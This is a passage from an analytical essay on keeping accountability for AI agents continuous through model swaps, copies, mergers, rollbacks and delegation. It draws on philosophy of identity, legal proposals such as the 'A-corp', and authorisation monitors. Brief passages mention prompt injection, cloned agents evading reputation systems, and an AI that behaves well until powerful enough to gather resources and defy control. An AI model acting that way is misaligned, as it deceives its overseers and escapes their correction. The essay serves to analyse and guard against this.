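# Keeping accountability continuous when AI agents are updated, delegated or retired

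## What accountability requires and how an AI agent changes

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools, memory and credentials that let it act on someone's behalf. By late 2025, agents were making purchases, sending emails and running code, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*. A party is accountable for an action when others can identify that party, make it explain the action, and make it bear consequences.

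An employee who placed an order in March is the same person in April, and the employer can ask them about it. An AI agent can change far more in that time. Its developer may replace the model, its operator may give it new tools or sell the business, and it may hand part of the work to other agents. Someone may also switch it off before anyone notices the harm it did. Accountability is continuous if, after these changes, a person or organisation still has to answer for what the agent did.

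### Accountability and its neighbours

Much of the writing on accountable AI starts from a definition of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks into its elements. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a manager or the general public. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, illustrates the relationship with clause 61 of Magna Carta, under which 25 barons watched over the king of England from 1215. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force. Kun treats the threat as indispensable because a powerful actor who faces no possible sanction can simply decline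 to reply.

Not everyone defines the term this way. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Bovens expects the actor to keep the forum informed regularly, whereas Lindberg's rival definition lets the forum demand an account at any time. This difference matters a good deal for software, because the right to demand an account is worth little if the operator has already deleted the agent and nobody kept a record.

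Cranefield and Oren think that software agents could give accounts, question the accounts of others and change their plans as a result. This seems plausible for the explaining part of the actor's role, but it is harder to make an agent face consequences. A forum can take away an agent's power to act, which is a real sanction, but it means nothing once the operator has switched the agent off. The agent also has no money of its own to compensate anyone, and it has no legal personhood, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*. So a person or an organisation has to be the party that finally answers.

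People often use "accountability" interchangeably with moral responsibility, legal liability or traceability. They are different things, and each can occur without the others.

Moral responsibility here means deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates it from answerability, the duty to give one's reasons. On its account, a person who has to answer may justify or excuse the conduct, and blame remains possible only if both attempts fail. A person can also deserve blame without ever being asked for reasons. Suppose an engineer happens to see that another company's agent is about to pay a forged invoice, and keeps quiet out of spite. The engineer deserves blame even if no law required a warning, no record shows that the engineer saw anything, and nobody is in a position to demand an explanation.

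Legal liability means that the law makes a party pay or suffer a penalty. Courts often look at fault first, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists the usual categories of intentional, reckless and negligent harm. Some rules impose liability without fault. Suppose a statute makes a warehouse owner pay for any fire that spreads from the building, and a fire of unknown cause destroys the warehouse and all its records, then spreads to the neighbours. The owner must pay them despite having done nothing wrong. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as a part of accountability, but this example is a reason to keep the two apart, because the owner can pay the neighbours but cannot tell them what happened.

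Traceability means that records let someone follow an outcome back through the steps that led to it. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in applications built on language models, includes traceability in its definition of accountability, alongside justification, oversight and redress. Traceability alone provides little accountability. For example, a hobbyist's bot might keep running for years after the hobbyist has died and the estate has closed, until an unforeseeable fault makes it delete a stranger's files. The log would record every step, but nobody would be left to blame, sue or question.

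Accountability can also exist when no one has done wrong or broken the law and there are no written records. The treasurer of a small club, which has never asked for written accounts, tells the yearly meeting from memory that last year's €200 went on a tent that a storm then wrecked. The members accept that the purchase was reasonable but would have preferred a barbecue, so they elect someone else. The treasurer was held accountable because the members knew whom to ask, got an explanation and imposed a consequence.

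The treasurer could answer from memory, but an agent often cannot. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents can lack persistent memory between interactions by default, and that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. An agent asked in April about what it did in March therefore generates a new answer, which may not match what happened. Accountability depends more on records for agents than for people, even though a record alone is not enough to hold anyone to account.

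### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The operator runs the agent and can change or stop it. A firm that runs its own agent is both principal and operator. The model developer trains and updates the underlying model. A relying party is a service, such as a bank, that receives the agent's credential and decides whether to accept it. There may also be an injured third party, someone the agent has harmed, who may have had no say in how it was set up.

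Control over the agent's parts lies with different parties:

| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the agent's outputs | The model developer, by retraining or replacing it; the operator, by switching to another model or modifying one that the developer has published for download |
| Instructions | A standing text that sets the agent's role and limits, plus the task at hand | The operator (standing text); the principal (task); an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads |
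| Tools | The programs and services the agent can call | The operator, by adding or removing them; the tool's provider, by altering the tool |
| Memory | What the agent stores from one session to the next | The agent, in the course of its work; the operator, by clearing or restoring it |
| Credentials | The keys, certificates and tokens by which the agent proves who it is or what it may do | The issuer, by granting or withdrawing them; the operator, by replacing or sharing them |

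Outsiders can change an agent's instructions (the second row) through prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model text designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time, based on developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025. The instructions an agent was following at a given moment may therefore differ from those in the operator's files.

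Nor does the name of a model settle which agent was at work. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, two deployments of one model can behave differently, and a single configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. (When a changed agent still counts as the same agent is a contested matter in its own right.)

The relying party and the injured third party are in the weakest position. A relying party such as a bank can refuse a credential, but it usually cannot see the model or the instructions behind it. An injured third party has even less power and information, and depends almost entirely on the records the others chose to keep.

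### Signatures, certificates and tokens

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. If one digit of a signed payment order is changed, the check fails. A successful check shows only that someone who had the secret key signed the message, not who that was. A date inside the message doesn't prove when it was signed, because the signer can write any date there.

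A public key is just a number, so the recipient needs a way to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation the recipient already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name until a particular date. Web browsers use certificates to check that they have reached a bank's real site, and companies use short-lived ones to identify running programs. Otsuka and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows the recipient is communicating with a trusted process but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

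An access token is a piece of data that gives its holder permission to take certain actions at a certain service, normally for a limited time. A server issues the token once someone has approved a request, and many services do this under a standard called OAuth 2.0. Most problems come from bearer tokens. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that any person or program that gets hold of a bearer token can use it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Engineers can reduce the danger by tying a token to a secret key, so that whoever presents the token must also prove they hold the key.

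An API key, a fixed string that opens a service to anyone who knows it, is cruder still. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. When five agents share one key, the service cannot use it to tell them apart. NIST describes a similar practice, in which people lend an agent their own password. The service may then record the agent's actions as the person's.

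### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a firm (the principal) uses a purchasing agent run by another company (the operator) on a model from a third company (the model developer). The agent signs its payment orders with a secret key, and the firm's bank (the relying party) pays when the signature is valid.

- **1 March.** The firm authorises the agent to spend up to €10,000.
- **10 March.** The model developer replaces the model.
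- **12 March.** The agent hands supplier checks to two sub-agents, meaning agents that receive a task or authority from another agent.
- **18 March.** A payment of €4,000 goes out.
- **20 March.** The operator's owners sell the company.
- **25 March.** The operator discovers that someone has copied the agent's signing key. Nobody knows when.
- **31 March.** The operator shuts the agent down.
- **20 April.** A supplier shows that the payment of 18 March was fraudulent.

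After an agent causes harm, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an investigator has to find out which system did it and who had given that system its authority. Because the agent and the companies around it kept changing, the investigator in this case needs two further answers, about the agent's condition at the time and about who is left to respond:

1. Which agent acted?
2. In what state was it?
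3. On whose authority did it act?
4. Who answers for it now?

The payment order carries the agent's signature, but this doesn't settle *which agent acted*. Because of the handover of 12 March, one of the sub-agents may have cleared a false supplier, and the purchasing agent may only have relied on the result. The copied key raises a more serious doubt, because the thief's signature would look identical to the agent's. If the thief had the key before 18 March, the thief could have signed the order, and then perhaps no agent acted at all. If the key was copied later, the signature is good evidence against the agent.

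The agent's *state* is in doubt because of the replacement on 10 March. The payment came eight days later, so the firm's good experience with the agent in the first week of March is weak evidence of how it behaved on the 18th. An investigator would want the model version, instructions, tools and memory as they stood on that day, and the shutdown of 31 March may have destroyed some of them. Kun regards updating an AI system as much of the purpose of holding anyone accountable, since people ultimately want better behaviour in future. But an update that repairs a fault also takes the faulty version out of service, and nobody can examine that version afterwards unless someone keeps a copy.

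The €4,000 payment was within the agent's *authority* as far as the amount is concerned, provided the agent had not already spent more than €6,000 of its €10,000 limit. But when the firm gave its permission on 1 March, the agent ran on a different model, and it is debatable whether the permission still applied after the model was replaced. The handover of 12 March also raises the questions of whether the firm allowed the agent to pass work on, and whether the sub-agents received power to pay suppliers or only to check them. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no standard in use lets a bank verify a chain of delegation with several links. If the thief signed the payment order, nobody authorised it.

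The sale of 20 March makes it less clear *who answers now*, because the operator has changed owners since the payment. The new owners may say they never agreed to take on this debt. The shutdown of 31 March removes the agent, so nobody can restrain it or rerun it to test an explanation. The supplier is left with the firm, the operator, the operator's former and present owners, and the model developer, each of whom has some reason to blame another.

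The sale, the discovery of the copied key and the shutdown all came after the money had gone, but any of them could prevent the supplier from finding out who was behind the loss.

### How things stand

In a November 2025 review, Bengio and colleagues described three approaches researchers had proposed to these problems: verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for single instances (so that an investigator could tell apart two conversations with the same model), and systems in which users set explicit permissions and logs record how the agent used them. They judged it too early to say whether any of these would be effective or practical at scale.

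Over the following year, work in the United States was mostly still about deciding what to build. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should outlast the task, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to tie its actions back to a human authorisation. Their draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

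NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, but for agent identity as a whole it was still setting out design principles on 27 October, in Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Its project to demonstrate working solutions was still only planned in November. The project's concept paper limits the first stage to agents inside enterprises, where one organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. A supplier who takes orders from another firm's purchasing agent may well be dealing with an untrusted external agent.

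## Deciding what counts as the same agent

To find out which agent approved the payment of 18 March, the investigator in the purchasing-agent example needs a way to count agents and to tell whether a changed agent is still the same one. Investigators can usually count and identify people by their bodies. But the parts of an AI agent can change separately, so two people who identify it by different parts can disagree about whether it still exists.

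### Six candidates and four hard cases

At least six things could make an agent the same agent over time: its *human principal*, its *model weights* (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds), its *running instance* (one execution of the program on particular machines), its *registered name* in a directory or contract, its *memory and goals*, and its *credential*.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that confusing different kinds of identity leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For example, a firm may want to know whether its agent still runs the model the firm tested. Neither a valid token nor the model card (the developer's published description of a model) proves which model is running.

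The table applies each candidate to four cases. In the model swap, the operator replaces only the model. In the copy, the operator duplicates the whole agent, including its key. In the merger, the operator combines the memories of two agents and continues under one name and one key. In the restoration, the operator returns the agent to last month's backup.

| What makes it the same agent | Model swap | Copy into two | Merger of two | Old version restored |
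|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human principal | Same agent | One agent | One agent if the principal was the same, otherwise unclear | Same agent |
| Model weights | New agent | One agent | One agent if both ran the same model | Same agent, unless the model has changed since the backup |
| Running instance | New agent, if the program restarts | Two agents | At most one of the two survives | New agent |
| Registered name | Same agent | One agent, until someone registers the copy | The agent whose name the operator keeps | Same agent |
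| Memory and goals | Mostly the same agent | Two agents with one past | One agent with two pasts | The earlier agent, without its recent past |
| Credential | Same agent | One agent, as long as both use the same key | The agent whose key the operator keeps | Same agent, if the key still works |

The purchasing agent went through a *model swap* on 10 March. If an agent is defined by its weights, a new agent took over that day, and the firm could shed an agent's obligations by upgrading it. Memory and goals are more likely to carry over. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that most of an agent's beliefs, goals and self-description survive a change of model, because they can be stored in external memory, but that the new model may use them differently. For instance, an agent might keep a stored rule to query unusual invoices but differ in which invoices it considers unusual.

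A registered name can easily stay the same when the system behind it is swapped, which makes it useful to fraudsters. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that fraudsters can run groups of cloned or model-swapped agents to evade reputation systems. A registered name may also have no agent behind it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system for registering agents, and found that most of the registered identities were placeholders.

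*Copying* also causes problems if agents are identified by their weights. Thousands of firms may use one model, and one firm's agent should not be held accountable for what another's did. Treating each running instance as a separate agent distinguishes the copies, but an instance may last only a few minutes, so after almost any delay in discovering a harm, the agent responsible would no longer exist. Identifying agents by credential doesn't distinguish the copies if both sign with the same key, because the bank then sees a single agent.

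A *merger* can hide a bad record. Suppose an operator has one agent that buys groceries and another that buys equipment, and the equipment agent has been paying a fake supplier. The operator combines their memories and keeps the grocery agent's name. Anyone who looks up that name finds a clean history, although the merged agent still has the fake supplier in its memory and may well pay it again.

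The *restoration* in the table is complete, but operators can also restore only part of an agent. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent whose written self-description called for careful answers. Tallam replaced the description with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of requests that rewarded speed, and then restored the original text but left the memories in place. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7. The score was 2.0 with the original text and no memories, 7.0 with the new text and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment covered only five tasks and one model family, and the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason to check exactly what an operator restored before accepting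 that the old agent is back.

Completely restoring an agent from a backup creates a different problem, because the agent loses its record of what happened after the backup was made. *The Artificial Self* points out that this weakens an AI in negotiations. If the AI pushes back, the other side can use what it learns against an earlier version that doesn't remember the encounter.

Asking an agent whether it is still the same agent doesn't help much. A model can give a consistent account of its identity while the settings and memories that guide its actions drift, according to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

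For many purposes, nobody has to choose a single candidate for what counts as the same agent. A bank that wants to stop payments needs the credential, an engineer looking for a fault needs the weights and memory as they were when it occurred, and a supplier who wants a refund needs the principal. Blame is harder to assign, because it seems to require that the one blamed is the one who acted.

### Locke and Parfit on blame

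The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing in different times and places. On his view, someone remains the same person through consciousness of past actions, which most readers take to mean memory, regardless of which body or soul carries that consciousness. Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign actions and their merit to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes this as the first explicit attempt to connect personal identity with wider ethical concerns such as responsibility.

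Locke drew a strict conclusion about punishment. If Socrates awake had no consciousness of what Socrates asleep had thought, it would be as wrong to punish him for those thoughts as to punish one twin for what the other did. By the same reasoning, nobody could justly blame a restored agent for anything it did after the backup. That would be very convenient for an operator, who could clear an agent of wrongdoing by deleting its memory. (The theory fits AI agents only by analogy in any case. Locke had conscious beings in mind, and retrieving a stored note is not obviously the same as remembering.)

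Memory also fades, which led Thomas Reid to object to Locke's test in 1785. He imagined a boy who steals apples, becomes an officer who at forty remembers the theft, and then becomes a general who at eighty remembers being the officer but has forgotten the apples. The general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy, yet he fails Locke's test because he has forgotten the theft. Later philosophers responded by basing identity on overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. An agent that keeps only thirty days of memory would then still be the same agent it was three months ago, provided that each month's version was strongly connected to the one before.

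Chains don't solve the problem of copying. If both copies of an agent are the same agent as the original, they must also be the same agent as each other, and then copy A is guilty of whatever copy B does next week. Derek Parfit's version of the psychological theory avoids this by adding that a later person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you in the same way.

Parfit then used a case of division to argue that identity matters less than people assume. Suppose surgeons move half of your brain into a new body, the other half is lost, and the person who wakes up has your memories and character. Most people would say that you have survived. Now suppose that both halves go into new bodies and both patients wake up. Each patient is related to you exactly as the single survivor was, but they are two people, so they can't both be you, and there is no reason to pick one over the other.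 Strictly speaking, then, neither is you. Yet it would be odd to regard this as being as bad as death, because nothing is missing from your relation to either patient. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, concludes that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter, and that the importance of identity derives from them. These relations can link one person to several and can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

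Suppose an operator copies the purchasing agent the day after it knowingly pays a false invoice. For Locke, both copies are responsible for the payment because both remember making it, but neither is responsible for what the other does afterwards. On Parfit's account, neither copy is the original. If blame requires identity, nobody is left to blame, and copying an agent would clear it of blame as effectively as wiping its memory. It seems better to let blame follow continuity, so that both copies inherit it. This goes beyond Parfit's argument, which concerns survival. The supplier should still be repaid only once, because it lost the €4,000 only once.

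Parfit also considered fusion, in which two people become one. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on this work, explains that he saw psychological connectedness as a matter of degree in all such cases. A merged agent that kept only a small part of the equipment buyer's memory and goals might then carry only a small part of the buyer's blame. Courts can adjust a penalty by degree, but they generally have to decide first whether someone is liable at all.

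The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, rather than the model or a particular piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which persists even though no single machine holds it throughout. Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, rejects the idea and associates it with Parfit's view of personal identity. If Chalmers is right, an operator who deletes the thread ends the agent, even though the model keeps running elsewhere.

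### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat the question as a legal one. They imagine someone in 2030 who accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model, and uses a group of small, cheap Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI arrives. The home network has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's, which the FBI says is a federal crime. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. An agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

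The first of two things missing from this story is *thin identity*, which ties each action of an AI to a human principal. It would let the FBI trace the build number to a person, and a court could then decide whether that person was liable. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. They expect people to resist it, because anyone who uses an agent risks some liability and is safer if nobody can trace the agent to them. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

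*Thick identity* distinguishes the agents themselves as lasting units with stable and coherent goals. In the story, it would show whether the eighteen Claudes were one agent or eighteen, and whether the Qwen agents were separate or extensions of the others. Investigators could establish one kind of identity without the other. For example, they might know that everything in the house ran on one resident's behalf but not how many agents there were.

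Locke asked whom it is just to punish. Arbel and colleagues want to know whose behaviour a punishment would change, so they look for groups of AI systems that act as if they share goals, and leave consciousness aside. These groups are hard to find because systems from different companies can work as a team and two copies of one model can compete. Outsiders also have to infer goals from behaviour, and two instances with different goals may behave alike for a while.

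### Should the law hold agents themselves liable?

Thin identity would be enough if the law only ever had to deal with people. The case for thick identity rests on three premises.

**Principals cannot fully control their agents.** An agent's goals come from its training data, the rewards it received in training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody knows exactly what goals result, and that watching every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart could be liable after one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Walmart should pay if it encouraged the violence or could easily have prevented it, but only the employee can prevent it at no cost. They add that some principals will be dead, penniless or abroad.

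Many legal scholars would say that the law should focus on people rather than on what counts as the same agent. In a 2015 passage that Arbel and colleagues quote, Jack Balkin wrote that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause benefits or injuries. Arbel and colleagues reply that holding a person liable doesn't deter anything if that person could not practicably have prevented the harm, and that it may also be unfair.

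This reply is only partly convincing. A firm that can't check every payment can still decide whether to use an agent and how much money to entrust to it. If it had to pay for every loss, it would probably make both decisions more carefully, and the supplier would get the money back. The argument about dead or penniless principals is stronger, but even then the law could hold the operator or the model developer liable, which is the kind of allocation Balkin has in mind.

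**A sanction deters only the agent it reaches.** Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If instead both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

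The law doesn't always have to know who did it. Arbel and colleagues themselves mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not tell which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Such an order still gives the guilty twin a reason to behave, but it makes the innocent twin pay too. With AI agents, the loss would be enormous if the same approach meant shutting down every copy of a popular model because one of them had committed fraud. So the premise holds up reasonably well as a claim about the harm done by sanctioning agents without knowing which one is responsible.

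**Capable agents respond to incentives.** An agent tries another tool when one fails and moves work elsewhere when a machine is slow. Arbel and colleagues infer that it will also take fines or the loss of assets into account if these would hinder its goal. They have put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs change.

Fines work on people because people feel fear and frustration, and an AI may feel neither. The paper answers this objection by using words like "want" only to describe behaviour. This seems right as far as it goes, since a chess program defends its queen without being afraid to lose it. But the paper also requires that an agent learn of the sanction while it is operating, and that the sanction affect something the agent is still trying to achieve. The Qwen agents in the story had been gone for months when the FBI arrived, so a fine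 can influence agents like these only if it falls on something that outlasts them.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity for this purpose, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but humans would own it, and a public registry would list the owners.

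The owner would begin by giving an AI manager a secret key with full control over the A-corp. The manager could then issue tokens with narrower powers. One copy might receive permission to inspect the network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check each token against the registry without having to know which copy held it, or whether that copy also existed yesterday. Anything done with a valid token would count as the act of the A-corp, which could not plead that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. (The position is more difficult if a thief has copied the key.)

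This supplies thin identity directly, because every signed action can be traced to an A-corp and through it to its owners. It also gives simple answers in most of the hard cases. A new model, a second copy or a restored version all act for the same A-corp as long as they use its keys, much as a company remains the same company after all its staff have changed.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Every agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and in this scheme the A-corp holds both. The manager therefore has a strong reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since any other system could spend the assets on something else. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul, and a second Claude, told to book one to Copenhagen, that offers to help. The first could let the second research taxis to the airport and grant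 it more power as trust grows. Managers will sometimes share control with the wrong systems, and their A-corps will tend to run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps should be those whose members have the same goals, so that a fine on the A-corp matters to the systems that control it.

No one has tested this prediction on real A-corps because none exist. The argument from selection also has a gap. Competition removes A-corps that waste their money, but one that profits from fraud and rarely gets caught would do well. Unless detection is good, selection may therefore produce agents that are coherent but not lawful.

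A more immediate worry is that an A-corp may have too little money to cover the harm it causes. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they put in. Someone could place €100 in an A-corp and let it run up €4,000 in damage. Victims could then identify the right defendant but recover almost nothing. The owner could also abandon the A-corp and start another. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the same weakness in markets that rely on reputation, where a bad record may not deter misconduct by an agent that can easily acquire a new identity.

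Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when it is a cover for fraud. Owners also remain liable for harm they order or negligently cause. They argue that registration and funding costs would discourage people from creating A-corps in bulk, and that cautious customers would avoid poorly funded ones. If all this proved insufficient, they say, legislators could remove limited liability altogether.

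These replies help a business partner more than a stranger. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, in arguing for compulsory registration, that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to choose a well-funded A-corp. The pedestrian would have to sue the owner and persuade a court to set limited liability aside. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital requirements would probably protect such people better.

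They also answer the broader objections that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do as it likes, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. They respond that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that the authorities can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. Lawful wealth would also give the AI more to lose, and other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to resist it. This is reassuring only while the authorities and the other A-corps are still strong enough to act.

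The other objection is that A-corps could gradually take over much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could limit their size or keep them out of critical sectors. These measures depend on voters keeping enough political power to enact them.

### Agents that keep learning

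An A-corp gives a group of agents a lasting legal name but does little to show how those agents have changed. *Governable Individuals*, a July 2026 proposal by Qin, Luan and colleagues, addresses this problem for robots that continue to learn after delivery. Such a robot stores memories, acquires skills and receives updates, and its owner may move it to a new body. Existing identifiers and activity logs attach to a registered name, but Qin, Luan and colleagues object that "the name outlives the substrate it named". After a month of use, the name may refer to a system that no longer exists. A digital fingerprint of the weights doesn't last long enough, because the first update makes it out of date.

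They propose basing identity on a written contract instead. It would set out what the robot is for, what it must never do, how much authority it has, which skills and bodies it may use, who may update it and how others can audit it. A short code computed from the contract, called the identity digest, would serve as its identifier. The robot could learn freely within the contract without changing the digest. Widening the contract would require the operator's signature and produce a new digest on a public record. (Whether an existing authorisation should survive such a change is a further question.) If the operator restored an earlier contract, its digest would also be restored.

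A separate program would enforce the contract by checking what each action would do. Qin and colleagues tested several such programs against 32 disguised attempts to break the rules. One that judged actions by their names let 75% of them through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through. That result applies to a restricted set of actions, and they accept that reliably checking arbitrary actions remains an unsolved problem. They also disclose that they built the systems they cite as examples, and they know of no robot that has completed its working life under such a scheme.

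The digest would settle some hard cases better than others. A change of model supplier counts as a change to the contract, so a declared swap would need a signature. But if a supplier replaced the model without declaring it, the digest would not change, and tests of the robot's behaviour might not reveal the swap. When Qin and colleagues put 24 test questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from two different companies, the answers were identical. Copying is also a problem, because two robots with the same contract would have the same digest, and an investigator would have to rely on their logs to tell which had acted.

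## Whether an authorisation survives an update, a copy or a rollback

On 1 March, the firm in the purchasing-agent example authorised an agent that ran on one model. By 18 March, a different model was choosing whom to pay. Whether the firm's permission still applied is a separate question from whether this was still the same agent. An agent can keep its name, memory and key through a change that the firm would never have accepted. Some definitions would also count it as a new agent after a mere restart, which can happen without giving the firm any reason to object.

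Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call this problem *authorisation continuity*. A principal gives an agent a grant, which is a specific permission with its limits. The grant is continuous if it still holds in a later state of the agent. An agent's state includes its model, instructions, memory, tools and sub-agents, as well as the stage of the task and the safeguards around the agent.

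Whether an authorisation is still valid is a separate question from how much harm the agent could do with it. Suppose parents leave a babysitter a house key and €50 for food, and the babysitter sends a cousin instead. The cousin can't spend more money or open more doors than the babysitter could have, but the parents never agreed to have the cousin in the house. If the babysitter comes as planned and finds €5,000 in an unlocked drawer, the permission is still valid, but the possible harm is much greater. To avoid both problems, the parents have to lock the drawer as well as say who may come.

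### A list of permitted changes and a ceiling

In the model that Zhang and Zhang published in July 2026, the principal sets a ceiling, written *B*, when issuing a grant. It is the set of all effects that the agent may ever have under that grant. An effect is a type of action together with whatever it touches, such as a payment to a supplier on an approved list. The principal also chooses how much of this authority the agent has at the start, and lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive. (The paper calls this list a transition envelope.)

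The agent's authority can then move up and down below the ceiling as the work requires. The system running the agent proposes a set of effects for the next stage. A monitor, which is a separate program that the agent can't alter, keeps only the effects that are also in *B*:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ *B*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. For example, the firm's ceiling might include comparing quotes, placing orders and paying approved suppliers, with the €10,000 limit as a separate budget. If the proposal is to place orders, pay approved suppliers and open a credit account, the monitor removes the permission to open a credit account because the ceiling doesn't include it.

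The agent can give up authority at any time. To gain more or exchange one power for another, it needs the evidence the grant specifies, such as a clean test run or an accountant's signature. Raising *B* itself requires a new grant from the principal, whatever evidence the agent has.

The fixed ceiling is a response to "earned autonomy", the common advice to give agents more freedom as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but object to letting a good record raise the ceiling, because the agent often produces the record itself and because competence isn't the same as resistance to attack. A purchasing agent that has placed fifty small orders without error may still obey an instruction hidden in the fifty-first invoice. Zhang and Zhang also show that if an agent can generate all the evidence a grant requires, the principal should assume that an attacker could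 expand the agent's freedom up to the ceiling. Requiring something the agent can't produce, such as the accountant's signature, can keep the effective limit lower.

### When a new model ends the grant

The monitor applies the list of permitted changes separately from the ceiling. Before each protected action, it checks every change since the principal issued the grant against the list. If any change is of a kind not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant, however small the action.

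If the firm had listed "new versions from the same developer" on 1 March, the grant would have continued through the replacement of 10 March. If it had listed only changes to memory, the grant would have stopped on 10 March, and the payment of 18 March would have been unauthorised even though the agent could have made an identical payment on the 9th. The new model had no new tools and no higher limit, so everything it could do was still under the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang make the same point about an agent that switches to another model provider. Its possible effects may be unchanged, but it may no longer be the agent the user approved.

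There is reason to stop an agent whose model has changed, even if it has gained no new powers. A ceiling high enough for useful work nearly always leaves room for harm. For example, a €4,000 payment to a false supplier that has got onto the approved list fits under the firm's ceiling. The firm was relying on a particular model's judgement to prevent such a payment, and that model has changed.

The firm in the example made no list, so nobody can say with certainty whether its permission lapsed. Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that matter into six classes, which for the purchasing agent might look like this:

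| Class of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The developer replaces the model, or the agent stores a new rule | Examine the agent again; continue only if the list covers the change |
| Capability | The agent gets access to another payment service | Recalculate the active authority; reduce it or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent hands supplier checks to sub-agents | Give the sub-agents less authority, tied to their part of the task |
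| Task or phase | The agent moves from comparing quotes to paying | Change the active authority at a fixed point |
| Trust context | The agent saves text from a supplier's email as a standing instruction | Track where the text came from; review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | The operator switches off logging or an approval step | Stop until someone outside the agent has approved the change |

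The classes overlap, since saving an email as an instruction also alters the agent's control state. A change of phase is the easiest to overlook because the agent itself doesn't have to change. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it may keep the same files, but its mistakes become much harder to undo.

### What the theorem guarantees

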